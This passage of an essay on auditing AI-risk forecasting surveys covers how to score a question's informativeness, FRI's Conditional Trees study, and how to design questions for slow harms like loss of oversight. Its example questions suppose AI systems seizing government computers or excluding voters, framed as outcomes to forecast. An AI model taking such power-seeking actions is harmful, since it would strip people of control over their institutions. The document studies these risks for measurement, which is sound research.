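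The life satisfaction question could also reveal a diffuse harm, since some forecasters worried about a "crisis in human purpose". The world average was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and the median forecasts for 2040 were mostly between 5.5 and 5.6. But respondents pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly affected the average. A slow loss of influence over institutions may not affect it much either. Other LEAP waves have covered the economy and AI's overall effect on society, so an audit of the whole survey would find fewer gaps than an audit of the risk wave alone.

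### What an answer is worth

Counting questions treats them all as equally useful. Tetlock told a class for the online magazine Edge (2015) that future tournaments should also consider how much a question reveals about the world. Organizers can estimate this by asking forecasters how the question's answer would change their belief about a larger concern.

Let b be someone's present belief that the larger harm will happen, and c the chance that the smaller question resolves Yes. After a Yes the belief would become b₁, and after a No it would become b₀. A simple measure of the question's value is the average squared change:

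value = c × (b₁ − b)² + (1 − c) × (b₀ − b)².

A question's value is how much its answer is expected to improve the Brier score for the larger question. The maximum is b(1 − b), where b is the forecaster's current probability that the larger harm will happen. This is the value of learning for certain whether it will. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that people will lose control of their institutions this century, the maximum is 0.09.

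| Invented question | Chance of Yes | Belief after Yes | Belief after No | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will clinicians' oversight scores fall? | 50% | 15% | 5% | 2.8% |
| Will an AI system seize a government's computers? | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 2.8% |
| Will a model pass a popular test by June? | 50% | 11% | 9% | 0.1% |

The question about the seizure is worth the same as the one about a fall in oversight scores, because the seizure would be far more shocking but is also far less likely. The question about the popular test may attract the most forecasters, but it is worth about a twenty-fifth as much as either of the others.

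FRI used this principle in a project from 2022 to 2023. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with a new forecast on each branch. The researchers turned the events into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how each answer would change their own estimates of this risk.

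The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. That ratio is based on quick guesses about tiny probabilities by only eight people. The platforms also hadn't chosen their questions for this purpose, but the result is still good evidence that a question's popularity is a poor guide to its value.

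The subjects differed too. Harms caused by AI made up 20% of the questions from the interviews but only 7% of a larger set from the platforms. However, the platforms had a higher share of social, political and economic questions, at 33% compared with 24%.

The second most informative question shows that a question about disempowerment can be both checkable and informative. It would resolve Yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country did any one of several things, such as keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months. It scored 3.55% of the maximum value, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the platforms. Still, it would not cover people who kept every legal right but no longer influenced any decision, and a judge would have to decide whether the AI system or the officials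 using it had excluded the voters.

These values all depend on the larger concern against which the questions are scored. McCaslin and colleagues defined extinction as a population below 5,000, so a question about slow harm earned credit only if its answer changed beliefs about near-total death. FRI's earlier definition of catastrophe would create a similar problem because it omitted AI takeover without collapse. The labour questions might score badly under either definition but well on a measure of people's influence over the economy. An auditor should therefore estimate a question's value separately for each harm on the list.

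Even a good question may narrow a disagreement only slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) expected one such question to close just 1.2 points (about 5%) of the 22.7-point gap between sceptical and concerned forecasters. If twenty questions each closed 5% of whatever gap was left, about 8 points would remain. The remaining gap would probably be larger in practice because the answers would overlap, though FRI hadn't measured by how much. Karger and colleagues therefore recommend groups of early warning signs that are each closely related to the long-run outcome but not to one another.

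The two camps also found different questions most informative. The concerned group's were mostly about alignment (whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend), while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A set of questions written by only one camp might do little to change the other's mind.

### Is the imbalance a mistake?

A set of questions mostly about sudden events would be reasonable if such events carry most of the risk, and some evidence suggests they do. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on a survey of 272 experts, who gave AI with dangerous capabilities the highest chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, at 21.5% if companies and governments stay on their present course. Attacks using AI were also among the top five risks.

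But the experts' estimates for slow harms were not much lower. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, they gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of a catastrophic outcome even if society took practical steps to reduce the risk, and they also put concentrated power above 10%. These estimates would justify asking more questions about sudden events, but not leaving out oversight entirely.

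The survey could include slow harms because it counted "civilizational-scale intangible impacts" as catastrophic, alongside a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Nobody will be able to score the resulting forecasts. One panellist called the question about inequality and unemployment "severely flawed because there has already been substantial harm". Limiting a set of questions to events avoids such problems, but the forecasts then can't show that events are the main danger, because the forecasters weren't asked about anything else.

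Supporters of strict questions also argue that people learn nothing from a forecast that can't be scored. Vague predictions let everyone claim success afterwards, and superforecasters earned their reputation on questions with clear and fairly quick answers. This is a good reason to turn a vague question into a ladder or give it to a panel, but a weaker reason to replace it with an easier one, because forecasters then learn about the substitute. It is uncertain whether skill on the substitute carries over to the original question. FRI asks what should follow if one camp turns out to be right about AI in 2030, but leaves open how far anyone should then trust that camp about 2100.

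Unscored expert judgement could cover what remains. Karger and colleagues propose making it more rigorous by randomly dividing skilled forecasters into teams and asking each team to predict the other's median answer. Teams would get a score within days, even on a question about 2100. The researchers advise caution because these scores are imperfect substitutes for real outcomes. Two teams that overlook the same harm can still predict each other's answers accurately. The method is useful for filling a gap, provided readers are told that the forecast has not been tested against a real outcome.

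### How to run an audit

The audit should begin with a list of harms, written before anyone looks at the available data. People who disagree about AI should write it together. Each entry should name who would lose what, as in "patients lose the protection of a clinician who can catch errors". An entry such as "loss of oversight" is too broad, because almost any question could seem to cover it.

Next, the auditor matches each existing question to the harm it is about and asks a few forecasters how much each possible answer would change their belief in that harm. A question doesn't count as coverage if neither answer would change anyone's belief. The employment question with its one-month limit might fail this test, since a No could occur in either a healthy job market or a steady decline.

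The harms without a useful question then need a design. For the three samples above, the choices might be these.

| Harm with no question | Suggested design | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians stop catching AI errors | Single indicator, from an audit with planted errors | The auditor knows the right answers |
| Readers get worse at telling true from false | Threshold on a change between two surveys | The same test can be repeated with fresh statements |
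| Ministers lose control of the budget | Expert panel with a ladder of levels | No statistic shows what ministers could have done |
| People lose influence across many institutions | Index, with its worst component published beside it | The signs appear in different places |

Some harms will still have no question because nobody will pay for the audit or agree on the judges. The platform should list these gaps beside its forecasts and give the reason for each, such as "No forecast: no one measures this." Otherwise, a reader who sees only a list of forecasts can easily mistake a missing forecast for a low probability. The platform can also include an estimate for these harms if it clearly labels the estimate as unscored.

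To find gaps that the list missed, the platform can also ask forecasters to suppose that AI has done serious harm by 2040, and to estimate the chance that every question in the portfolio will still have resolved as if nothing were wrong. A forecaster who gives a 20% chance of serious harm, and thinks the portfolio would miss 40% of such cases, sees an 8% chance of a harm that no question would detect. Ryan Greenblatt's comment on how much FRI's definition left out was an estimate of this sort. The platform should ask those who give the highest estimates what harms they have in mind, and the auditor can add their answers to the list before the next round of questions.
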